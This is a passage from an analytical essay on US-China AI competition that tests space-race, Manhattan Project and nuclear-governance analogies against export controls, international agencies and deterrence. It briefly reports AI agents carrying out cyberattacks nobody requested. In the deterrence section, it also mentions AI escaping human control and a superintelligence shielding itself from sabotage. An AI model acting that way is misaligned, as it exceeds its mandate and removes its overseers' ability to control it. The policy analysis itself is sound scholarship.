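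Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The missile gap supports part of Kreps's case, since better information did correct the American estimates. But that information came from satellites, and building missiles faster would not have provided it.

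The history is useful for a third problem, public mobilisation, mostly as a warning to politicians. In *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight*, Launius (2003) reviewed opinion polls and found that most Americans in the 1960s didn't think Apollo was worth its cost, except around the time of the landing. Congress could pay for it anyway, because most people had to contribute little besides taxes.

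AI companies need more from the public than the space programme did, because people have to live near data centres. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports this remark and also describes state lawmakers proposing limits on data centres at a record pace, as residents complain about electricity prices, water and noise.

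### No finish line and no single programme

Unlike the moon race, which had an end everyone could recognize, competition over AI has no agreed finish line. AGI is the usual candidate, but people define it differently, and China's government may not be aiming for it. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to build AGI. If so, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose to China in putting AI to use across the economy. Kreps and colleagues cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five separate races between the two countries.

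AI also lacks a single state programme. NASA cancelled its last three planned moon landings in 1970 because its budget was shrinking. No American official can end competition over AI in the same way, because the companies are mainly competing with one another. OpenAI would still want to beat Anthropic if China stopped developing AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the companies as being in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash".

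Finally, landing on the moon had almost no use beyond winning the race, so both countries could stop once one of them had done it. AI keeps earning money and helping armed forces, and there is no obvious point at which a government could declare victory and turn to cooperation. Anyone who hopes for cooperation like the Apollo-Soyuz docking of 1975 will have to arrange it while the competition continues.

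### Space race, arms race or technology race

People often use these three terms as if they meant the same thing, but they describe competitions with different prizes and different dangers.

| | Space race | Arms race | Technology race |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rivals want | Prestige from being first | More military strength than the other side | Better technology, and the income and influence it brings |
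| When it ends | When one side reaches the goal | When the sides agree, run out of money or fight | Usually never |
| Cost of losing | Embarrassment | Exposure to attack or threats | Lost sales and influence, though the loser can often catch up |
| Example in AI | Xinhua's celebration of R1 | Military drones that choose their own targets | Companies releasing competing models |

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its military in response to the other. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that competition over AI doesn't meet this definition, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon and armed forces were spending only a small share of their budgets on it. He still worries that armed forces will rush unsafe systems into service for fear of falling behind.

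A defender of the term could reply that military budgets are the wrong measure, because private companies pay for most AI research and armed forces can buy or adapt the results. A country's military strength could therefore grow quickly while its defence budget hardly changed. This is a reasonable objection to Scharre's measure, but it doesn't show that each side's spending responds to the other's. Companies seem to do much of this spending in response to customers and investors instead.

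The choice of term matters because each suggests a different remedy. Officials who see an arms race will think about arms control and worst cases, while those who see a technology race will think about research funding and trade. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talking about a race can also help start one, since each side hears that the other is preparing to win.

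### Why a race can make safety research backfire

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to study dangerous technology races. In its model, two rivals want to deploy a powerful technology first, and each can improve its chances by giving up some safety, though a disaster would hurt both. The paper reports that investment in safety can raise the risk of disaster, and that close rivals can be more dangerous than distant ones. A simpler model of the same kind, with invented numbers, gives both results.

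1. Each rival decides what share of the possible safety corners to cut, from none to all.
2. If both cut the same share, each has a 50% chance of winning. Every extra percentage point that one of them cuts adds half a point to its chance.
3. The winner deploys the technology. If it has cut every corner, the chance of a disaster is *m*. If it has cut half of them, the chance is half of *m*.
4. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides.

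Suppose the rivals are level and the chance of a disaster is currently *R*, whoever wins. On average, winning is then worth 1 − 2*R* and losing is worth −*R*, a difference of 1 − *R*. Cutting more corners raises a rival's chance of winning at a rate of one half, so the expected gain is ½(1 − *R*). It also raises the risk of disaster at a rate of *m* in the half of cases where that rival wins. A disaster turns a win worth 1 into an outcome worth −1, so the expected loss is ½ × 2 × *m* = *m*. Each rival keeps cutting corners until the gain equals the loss, which happens when *R* = 1 − 2*m*, or until it has no corners left to cut.

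| Risk if the winner cuts every corner (*m*) | Share of corners each rival cuts | Actual risk of disaster (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 22% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 33% | 100% | 33% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

Better safety research lowers *m*. In the first row, the technology is so dangerous that nobody cuts corners on safety. As research makes it less dangerous, the rivals take fewer precautions so they can go faster, much as a driver with better brakes may drive less carefully, and the actual risk rises from 0% to 33%. Once they have no precautions left to cut, further research makes everyone safer. A modest safety advance can therefore increase the risk in a race where a large one would reduce it.

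Suppose *m* is 40% and one rival has a head start so big that it would be sure to win if both cut the same share of corners. The leader then cuts only 21% of them, because it has less need to gamble, while the laggard cuts 79%. The leader wins 71% of the time, and the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 15%. Most of the remaining risk comes from cases where the laggard wins. With different numbers, a large lead could be more dangerous than a small one because it makes the laggard desperate.

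The answer also depends on how much each side fears losing. If both consider defeat as bad as a disaster, the rivals in the first row go from cutting no corners to cutting all of them, and the risk rises from 0% to 50%. Bessent came close to saying defeat is that bad with his remark about there being no day after tomorrow. If both sides come to believe such claims from officials, the race becomes more dangerous even though the technology is the same.

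Such models can show what could happen but not how likely it is. This one assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety work always slows development. But some safety work also makes AI more useful, so companies have a reason to do it even in a race.

### Amodei's essay and the argument over slowing down

The effect of a lead in AI became a practical question in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then getting companies in democracies to agree on limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *What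 the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressing support within hours.

Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", so he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from China. The democracies' lead is the head start from the model. It allows the leader to be careful, and chip controls are meant to preserve it.

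In reply, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to slowing down at all. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. Karpf agreed with Amodei that the commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

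Bauschard asked, "Lead in what?" A better model doesn't produce drones by itself. Someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. He also pointed out that Amodei fears AI may escape human control but assumes, when writing about China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. A large American lead might also look to Beijing like "a closing window", giving it a reason to act while it still could.

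In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still held that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supported continued export controls and coordination with China on safety, including a new hotline for reporting incidents.

The best reason to take the AI race seriously is that a lead may grow by itself. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, a country that is a few months ahead could pull further away and then use its advantage in cyberattacks, weapons or the economy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the United States and its allies have only a limited period to set the terms of the competition. If leads do grow this way, being first would matter far more than it did in space, where the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person but lost the race to the moon. People who believe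 this have a good reason to compete, but the space race is a poor analogy for their case because it suggests that a lead is easy to overturn.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, questions whether there is such a short window. It notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date is now 2028. A forecast that slips by a year isn't necessarily wrong, and Amodei says AI development has sped up sharply since the summer of 2026. But faster progress doesn't show that a lead will last, because rivals can copy published methods, steal models or train their own models on the answers of better ones.

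### Who is ahead?

In 1960 the intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they agreed that missiles were what they should count. There is no such agreement about what to count in AI. One possible measure is the number of data centres. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many as China, though the counts vary because sources define a data centre differently. A count also doesn't reflect how large each site is.

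Chan puts the capabilities of China's best models only "several months or more" behind those of America's, despite the gap of more than ten to one in data centres. These findings are compatible because a developer doesn't need all of a country's data centres to train a model, and good engineering can make up for some missing chips.

The right measure depends on the decision. Someone assessing export controls should look at chips and compute, but for defending a power grid, what the best available Chinese model can do in a cyberattack should matter more, even if China has far fewer data centres. China could be in a stronger position on a third measure, how widely a country uses AI, than on either of these.

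Liu and Widder go further and argue that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. All four groups discussed the chips used to train the model, which Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American limits on exports to China.

| Who was writing | What the chips meant to them |
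|---|---|
| American officials | A control point that leaks |
| Xinhua's website | A blockade that failed |
| Users of Reddit, an American forum | Nvidia's share price |
| Users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site | China's continuing dependence on Nvidia's software |

Liu and Widder think that talk of a race sustains itself. Governments use it to justify restrictions and spending, then point to the results as proof that there is a race. American export controls, for example, led Nvidia to make a weaker chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek did well with that chip, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls. They could have taken DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that large data centres mattered less than people had thought, but concluded instead that the country should build them faster.

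The study is good evidence that people interpret the same event to fit what they already believe, as Jervis found with foreign policy officials. But it covers only one company's model, and people who post on Reddit and Zhihu aren't typical of their countries. It also doesn't show that the competition is imaginary. Export controls affect what Chinese companies can build, whatever people call them, and officials deciding on the next set of controls still need to know how far apart the two countries are.

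### The comparisons that Chinese officials make

Chinese officials draw on the same period of history but tend to choose different events. Sometimes they invoke the Cold War itself, as an accusation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". In the state-owned *Global Times*, the researcher Liu Shaoshan argued that once people say AI will determine national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". American politicians who talk about a new Cold War make the accusation easier to believe.

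The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China had its own Sputnik moment when AlphaGo, a program made by the British company DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and two months later China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials had been working on the plan before the match, so AlphaGo probably did more to build support for it than to cause it.

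Chinese leaders prefer to compare their own efforts to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons in the 1960s and a satellite in 1970. The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, and China finished the work without them. When President Xi Jinping told senior party leaders in April 2025 to mobilise the whole nation's resources for AI, he used a phrase that Chinese officials associate with the programme. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, had made a similar comparison in March, saying that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough" and that foreigners had tried to hold back both China's space science and its chip-making.

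Someone who reasons from this history will expect export controls to fail and to make China more self-reliant. The history is a better comparison than Sputnik in one respect, because it concerns a country trying to build something that others refuse to sell it. But China needed only a few bombs and a single satellite, and its government was willing to spend almost any amount on them. Competing in AI takes millions of advanced chips, which must be made cheaply enough for companies to use and replaced every few years. The Chinese company Huawei can already design and make AI chips, but it has difficulty making enough of them, a problem the bomb programme did not have.

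## What carries over from nuclear weapons to AI?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the commission's top recommendation, and that private AI companies would get contracts lasting several years. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's.

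A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025). The mission aims to double the productivity of American science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The department has also posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports.

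These two plans have little in common. The commission wanted the government to pay companies to reach AGI before China does, while the Genesis Mission gives scientists AI tools for many kinds of research. Neither plan would make AI state property, whereas the bomb belonged to the state.

### Which part of nuclear history?

Hatz sorted the 43 works in her review by the problem each addresses, and each group draws on a different part of nuclear history.

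| Problem | Nuclear history that writers use | A typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Fission research from 1938, and the first plans to control it | Secrets leak, and ambitious plans get a hearing only briefly |
| Strategy between rival countries | Deterrence, and limits on the spread of weapons | Rivals accept limits once both feel vulnerable |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties | Inspect hardware, because software is hard to inspect |
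| Safety at home | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Make the developer show that a system is safe |

Writers also disagree about which nuclear danger AI most resembles. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison than the usual one, sudden all-out war. Nuclear winter is the disruption of climate and harvests that could follow such a war. The paper's reason is that AI is already causing uncertain damage that spreads from one system to another.

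Hatz argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons can supply concepts, warnings and bold options even if AI doesn't closely resemble them. That is a fair defence of the research, but a comparison that doesn't depend on likeness can't support predictions. The plans of 1946 show that governments once discussed giving an international body a monopoly over a dangerous technology, so it isn't absurd to discuss one for compute, though the plans give no reason to think it would work.

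Hatz also included only works that draw on a nuclear case to give advice about AI. If someone looked at nuclear history, found nothing useful and wrote about aviation instead, their work wouldn't be among the 43. The review therefore gives a good picture of how people use the comparison, but not of how often it helps.

### Building the technology

The United States Army took over the bomb programme in 1942. Within three years it had spent about $2 billion and built two kinds of bomb. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Roughly nine-tenths of the money went on plants to produce the explosive material, and much less went to the laboratory at Los Alamos. Companies built and ran most of these plants, but the government owned them and was the only customer. The chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar above its costs.

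Private companies, rather than the state, led the development of American AI. This is the historian Adam Tooze's main objection to the comparison in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026), the Arabic edition of a *Financial Times* column. AI grew out of search engines and advertising software, at a time when research spending had moved from the state to companies. Technology firms first paid for it with their own cash and later turned to Wall Street. Tooze grants that private contractors did well out of nuclear weapons, on which the United States spent about $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996. But he sees the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy, and points out that it began an era of publicly funded university science that the Trump administration opposes.

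Who funds a technology affects who can stop it. *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), the newsletter that accompanied the column, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A president could have cancelled the bomb with one order and lost only the money already spent, whereas halting AI development today would hurt pension funds, lenders and much of the construction industry, all of whom would object. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe, people also suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their own companies, a suspicion nobody had about the physicists of 1945.

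Tooze's second complaint is that historical comparisons console people. The story of the Manhattan Project ends with the right side winning, and people who tell it say less about Hiroshima. This may be true of the Genesis Mission order, which mentions victory in the Second World War, but the historian Niall Ferguson, whose case for negotiation comes later in this section, uses nuclear history to frighten his readers.

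The second big difference is that the Manhattan Project had a single product, and its managers could tell when it worked. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, stress that AI is a general-purpose technology whose most common uses will probably be commercial. Even in armed forces, it will often help people make decisions or maintain equipment. Nuclear fission has civilian uses too, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about nuclear power often turn into debates about weapons. A crash programme for AGI would therefore have a vaguer goal than the bomb programme, and its managers would have to decide what counted as success.

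The nuclear history is more useful on secrecy. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who saw early that a chain reaction was possible, tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish their work on fission. Katja Grace, whose study is in Hatz's review, judges that he had limited success at best, though he probably made them more aware of what their research could lead to. The Army's much stricter secrecy also failed. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy on 29 August 1949.

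According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the leaks that a leading AI developer's rivals would be close behind it, because key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. He therefore thinks the developer would not have enough of a lead to leave most of its safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, as some people hope. This probably understates the problem, because AI companies publish papers, lose staff to one another and sell access to their models, none of which the Army allowed.

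The commission's proposal also leaves out that the Manhattan Project continued after the reason many scientists had joined it was gone. They believed they were racing Hitler to the bomb, but Germany had given up on building one during the war, and Allied investigators found papers showing this in late 1944. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of this. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 others signed a petition to limit the bomb's use, which had no effect. As with the missile gap, a government was racing a rival that was much further behind than it feared. A private industry with investors to repay may be even harder to redirect than a large government project.

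### Who gives the order, and who checks the machine

An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this authority with that of people such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who decide when their companies release new models. She finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans dislike the present arrangement according to polls, and some other nuclear countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

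Releasing an AI model differs from ordering a nuclear launch in how the harm happens. A nuclear launch kills people within about half an hour, and the president knows this when giving the order. A released model does harm later, if criminals or hostile governments misuse it, and the executive who released it may never learn who misused it.

Control is easier to share for AI than for nuclear weapons because the decisions are less urgent. The US president has sole authority to launch mainly because enemy missiles might already be on their way, leaving only minutes to decide. Nothing forces a company to release a model within minutes. A board, an outside tester or a government agency could take part in the decision, which would delay the release by some weeks. That delay would matter commercially but wouldn't threaten survival.

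Gibbons argues that analysts have also neglected two other parts of the comparison, safety and the Manhattan Project framing. She thinks a closer look at all three parts shows why the American government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The commission's proposed programme "dedicated to racing" would leave the government with less time.

Nuclear power has a longer record of ordinary regulation than nuclear weapons, and the works in Hatz's fourth group draw on it. One recommendation is what Akash Wasil and colleagues call "affirmative safety". A company that wants to run a reactor must show the regulator that the risk of an accident is below a set limit, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the reactor is dangerous. An AI developer could face the same duty before training or releasing a model. Other works look at incident reporting, which lets every operator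 learn from one operator's near miss, and at nuclear liability law. That law makes the operator of a plant responsible for an accident even if another company supplied the faulty part, limits how much the operator must pay, and requires insurance or government backing for the rest.

These rules transfer better than most of the nuclear comparison because a country can adopt them without a rival's consent. Their weak point is that AI risks are hard to measure. A reactor engineer knows the main ways in which a core can overheat and can estimate how likely each one is. AI developers can't yet list the ways in which a model might fail, so a limit on risk would be easy to write into law but hard to check. Hatz also lists the opacity of AI models and technology companies' control over them among the challenges for regulators. Still, in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*,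 LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing an international framework, as it was with nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

International control of atomic energy was a serious proposal for a short time after the war. The physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider it. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by an American committee, argued that inspectors alone could never keep a country from secretly turning a power programme into a weapons programme. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries would be allowed only harmless activities, so anyone running a dangerous one would be breaking the rules, whatever the excuse.

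In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations, adding punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, then discuss inspection. Neither side would disarm or open up before the other. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own. By the end of the year the plan had little chance, although the United Nations kept discussing it for some time.

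Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations with AI in mind. As Hatz summarises it, they blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics in the United States. Secrecy harmed the American side too, because officials make worse decisions when they can't discuss the facts with colleagues, and a rival has less reason to trust them. Zaidi and Dafoe don't conclude that such plans are hopeless. The bomb had made such an impression that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered ideas that would have seemed naive a few years earlier. A shocking event involving AI might create a similar opportunity, and people who already had a workable plan would be best placed to use it.

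Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, also in Hatz's review, put more weight on fairness. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, since only the Americans would know how to build a bomb if the plan failed. Rivals will probably react the same way to an AI plan that locks in one country's lead. This matters for the debate about slowing down AI because Anthropic has said, in a line Ferguson quotes, that American policy should aim "to lock in a 12-24 month lead", while its chief executive also wants China's cooperation on safety. China may accept some technical cooperation on those terms, such as a hotline for accidents, but it is much less likely to accept limits on its own models that would keep it behind.

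The Baruch Plan is only one case, a problem Zaidi and Dafoe mention. Stalin might have refused any plan that let foreigners into Soviet territory, however fair, and if so, the lesson about fairness would be wrong.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, did better with a smaller aim. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the others agreed not to build any in return for help with nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear countries small. They doubt that the United States and China yet agree on what would make AI stable. Nick Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless propose an AI version, which they call "NPT+", that would limit advanced AI to a few countries that agree on how to use it and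 share the benefits. This would also be open to the best-known complaint about the treaty, that it divides the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't.

### Uranium and chips

Controls on nuclear weapons focus on material because the basic ideas have been public for decades. Uranium is fairly common, but less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Raising that share to weapons grade takes a large, specialised plant, and making plutonium, the other bomb material, takes a reactor. Inspectors can therefore watch a limited number of sites and track the material going in and out. For planning purposes, the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for a bomb.

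Girish Sastry and colleagues apply the same logic to advanced chips, in a paper that Hatz reviews. They argue that so few companies supply these chips that governments can control them in a way they can't control data and algorithms. Horowitz and Kahn, who oppose the comparison, describe the same concentration. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a bargain based on this concentration. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out.

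Whether chips can play the part of uranium depends on properties that one can compare directly.

| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Weights of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a few plants control the supply? | Yes | Yes for now | No, once a copy is outside the company |
| Can an inspector detect it? | Often, by its radiation | Not the chip itself; a large data centre is visible and uses a lot of power | Hardly |
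| How much is dangerous? | A few kilograms | Many thousands for training; far fewer to run a finished model | One copy |
| Does theft leave a gap in the accounts? | Yes | Yes | No, since the owner still has the original |
| Does it lose value with age? | Very slowly | Within a few years | As better models appear |

Chip controls compare better with nuclear controls than critics sometimes allow, because they can leak and still slow a rival down. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that chips can't be controlled. But 10 kilograms of smuggled plutonium is enough for a bomb, while a thousand smuggled chips are only a small part of what a frontier training project needs. Chips also wear out and become outdated, so they constantly need replacing, which gives the countries that make new ones some continuing influence.

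Horowitz and Kahn's other objections are stronger. Chip controls give foreign companies a strong reason to develop substitutes, and China has the money and the engineers to try. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of compute needed for a given result. For these reasons, they see export controls as a way to gain time, and say that what matters is how a government uses it. Plutonium controls don't face the same problem with algorithms, because better software can't reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needs to almost nothing.

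The most important difference is that a trained model is a file and can easily be copied, whereas a nuclear weapon can't. Sastry and colleagues accept that published or stolen weights have no direct nuclear counterpart and could undermine controls on hardware, but their argument for controlling inputs doesn't require chips to resemble uranium in every way. That argument is strongest before training is finished. After that, guarding a model is more like guarding a secret, which the Manhattan Project did poorly.

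### An IAEA for AI

Altman has called for an international agency on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held it up as a guide. The idea is attractive partly because the IAEA has existed since 1957, which shows that such an agency is possible. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't making weapons with it, so a country that joins gets something in return for letting inspectors in. An AI agency could offer poorer countries models and expertise on the same terms. It would also give governments their own technical staff, so that they didn't have to take the companies' word about risks.

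A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. But before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The agency later gained wider powers, but North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to act on it. Wasil, one of several critics in Hatz's review, counts this weakness in enforcement against using the agency as a model for AI.

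AI inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and perhaps check how heavily they were being used. They could not easily tell whether the chips were training a medical model or one for cyberattacks. They would have no reliable way of finding a stolen copy of a model, an undeclared improvement in an algorithm, or a user putting an ordinary program to harmful use. Other critics mention the speed of AI, the role of companies, and the lack of agreement about its dangers. Even after Hiroshima had shown the danger of nuclear weapons, it took twelve years to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency.

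Mauricio Baker disagrees with the pessimists. In a study that Hatz also covers, he thinks that checking an AI treaty could be about as difficult as checking nuclear treaties, which governments managed, provided they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. The advance work matters because the methods for nuclear treaties took years to develop. Alan Hickey adds that a treaty works better if inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. They could tell missiles apart by type, but the same AI model may both write advertisements and find security flaws.

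Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear regime as a model for AI. They see it as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and America's Food and Drug Administration. They add that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time from these more practical efforts.

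Their alternative suits most uses of AI, including bank loans, medical devices and vehicles, but it suits the worst dangers less well. Airlines follow common standards because they all want to land at one another's airports, but a government building a secret cyberweapon has no such reason to comply. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025 that it was uncertain whether models helped unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, and remarked that nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. The argument that AI isn't a weapon has become less persuasive as models have improved at cyberattacks. A general-purpose technology can have some narrow and dangerous capabilities, and governments could inspect those while leaving the rest to ordinary regulators. Several writers in Hatz's review prefer a mixture of this sort to copying any one institution.

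### Deterrence and "mutual assured AI malfunction"

Mutual assured destruction means that two countries can each destroy the other, even after suffering a surprise attack. By the later 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that no first strike could eliminate. Attacking would have been suicidal, so neither side had reason to attack or to fear that the other would. In 1972 they agreed to limit their defences against missiles, since a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

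In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted this idea to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. As Hatz describes it, their "mutual assured AI malfunction" would deter any country from trying to dominate the others with such a system, because rivals could attack the data centres and other infrastructure it depended on. A rival might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the site. Their wider strategy also includes strengthening American industry and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

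The nuclear version needed several conditions, and the AI version meets only some of them.

| Condition for mutual assured destruction | Does "malfunction" meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each side can do the other unbearable damage | Partly. Sabotage could delay a project, but staff, algorithms and copies of the model might survive |
| A first strike can't take away the victim's power to respond | Only at first. A finished superintelligence might protect itself from sabotage, which is why the rival has to act early |
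| Each side can tell when the other has crossed the line | Doubtful. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, but not a breakthrough in training |
| Each side can tell who attacked | Yes for bombs, often no for cyberattacks |
| Neither side gains by striking first | No. The plan works by striking first |

The last row is the most serious. Mutual assured destruction is stable because a leader who suspects an attack can wait and still retaliate if the suspicion proves correct. Under the AI version, a leader who waits too long may lose the chance to respond, and so has to act on uncertain information about activity inside a rival's data centre. Such information can be very wrong, as US estimates of Soviet missiles were during the supposed missile gap.

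The plan's threat to disrupt a data centre is much easier to believe than the nuclear threat it is modelled on. A threat to destroy a country over a small offence was never very believable, because carrying it out would have meant suicide. Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a closer analogy than the Cold War, because their aim was to stop a programme before it succeeded. The Stuxnet computer program damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. But Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme without ending it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas a country that bombed American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a nuclear power.

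Seth Baum and colleagues also apply deterrence to AI, but reach nearly the opposite result. According to Hatz, they suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to nuclear deterrence, since the threat is to respond to an attack. But it can't easily be combined with the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, because if the threat of retaliation keeps everyone from sabotaging data centres, nobody can use sabotage to stop a bid for superintelligence.

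Horowitz and Kahn's third objection is that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as with engines or aircraft carriers, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even one old bomb changes how others treat it. If so, there may be no clear moment at which a rival's progress in AI would justify an attack. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception by giving the first country to build it a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Deterrence by sabotage therefore depends on superintelligence being such an exception and on rivals being able to see it coming.

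### Ferguson's case for détente

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, June 2026) defends the comparison and likens the present to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Ferguson's evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. It found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Ferguson wrote that the United States would have such models at least six months before China did.

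Ferguson thinks the danger lies in what China might do in that time. Truman showed restraint when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, but Ferguson sees little restraint in Washington today and thinks President Xi could reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack. China might then move first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that give the United States its lead. It could do this without an invasion, starting by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. The United States would then have to decide whether to fight over that claim.

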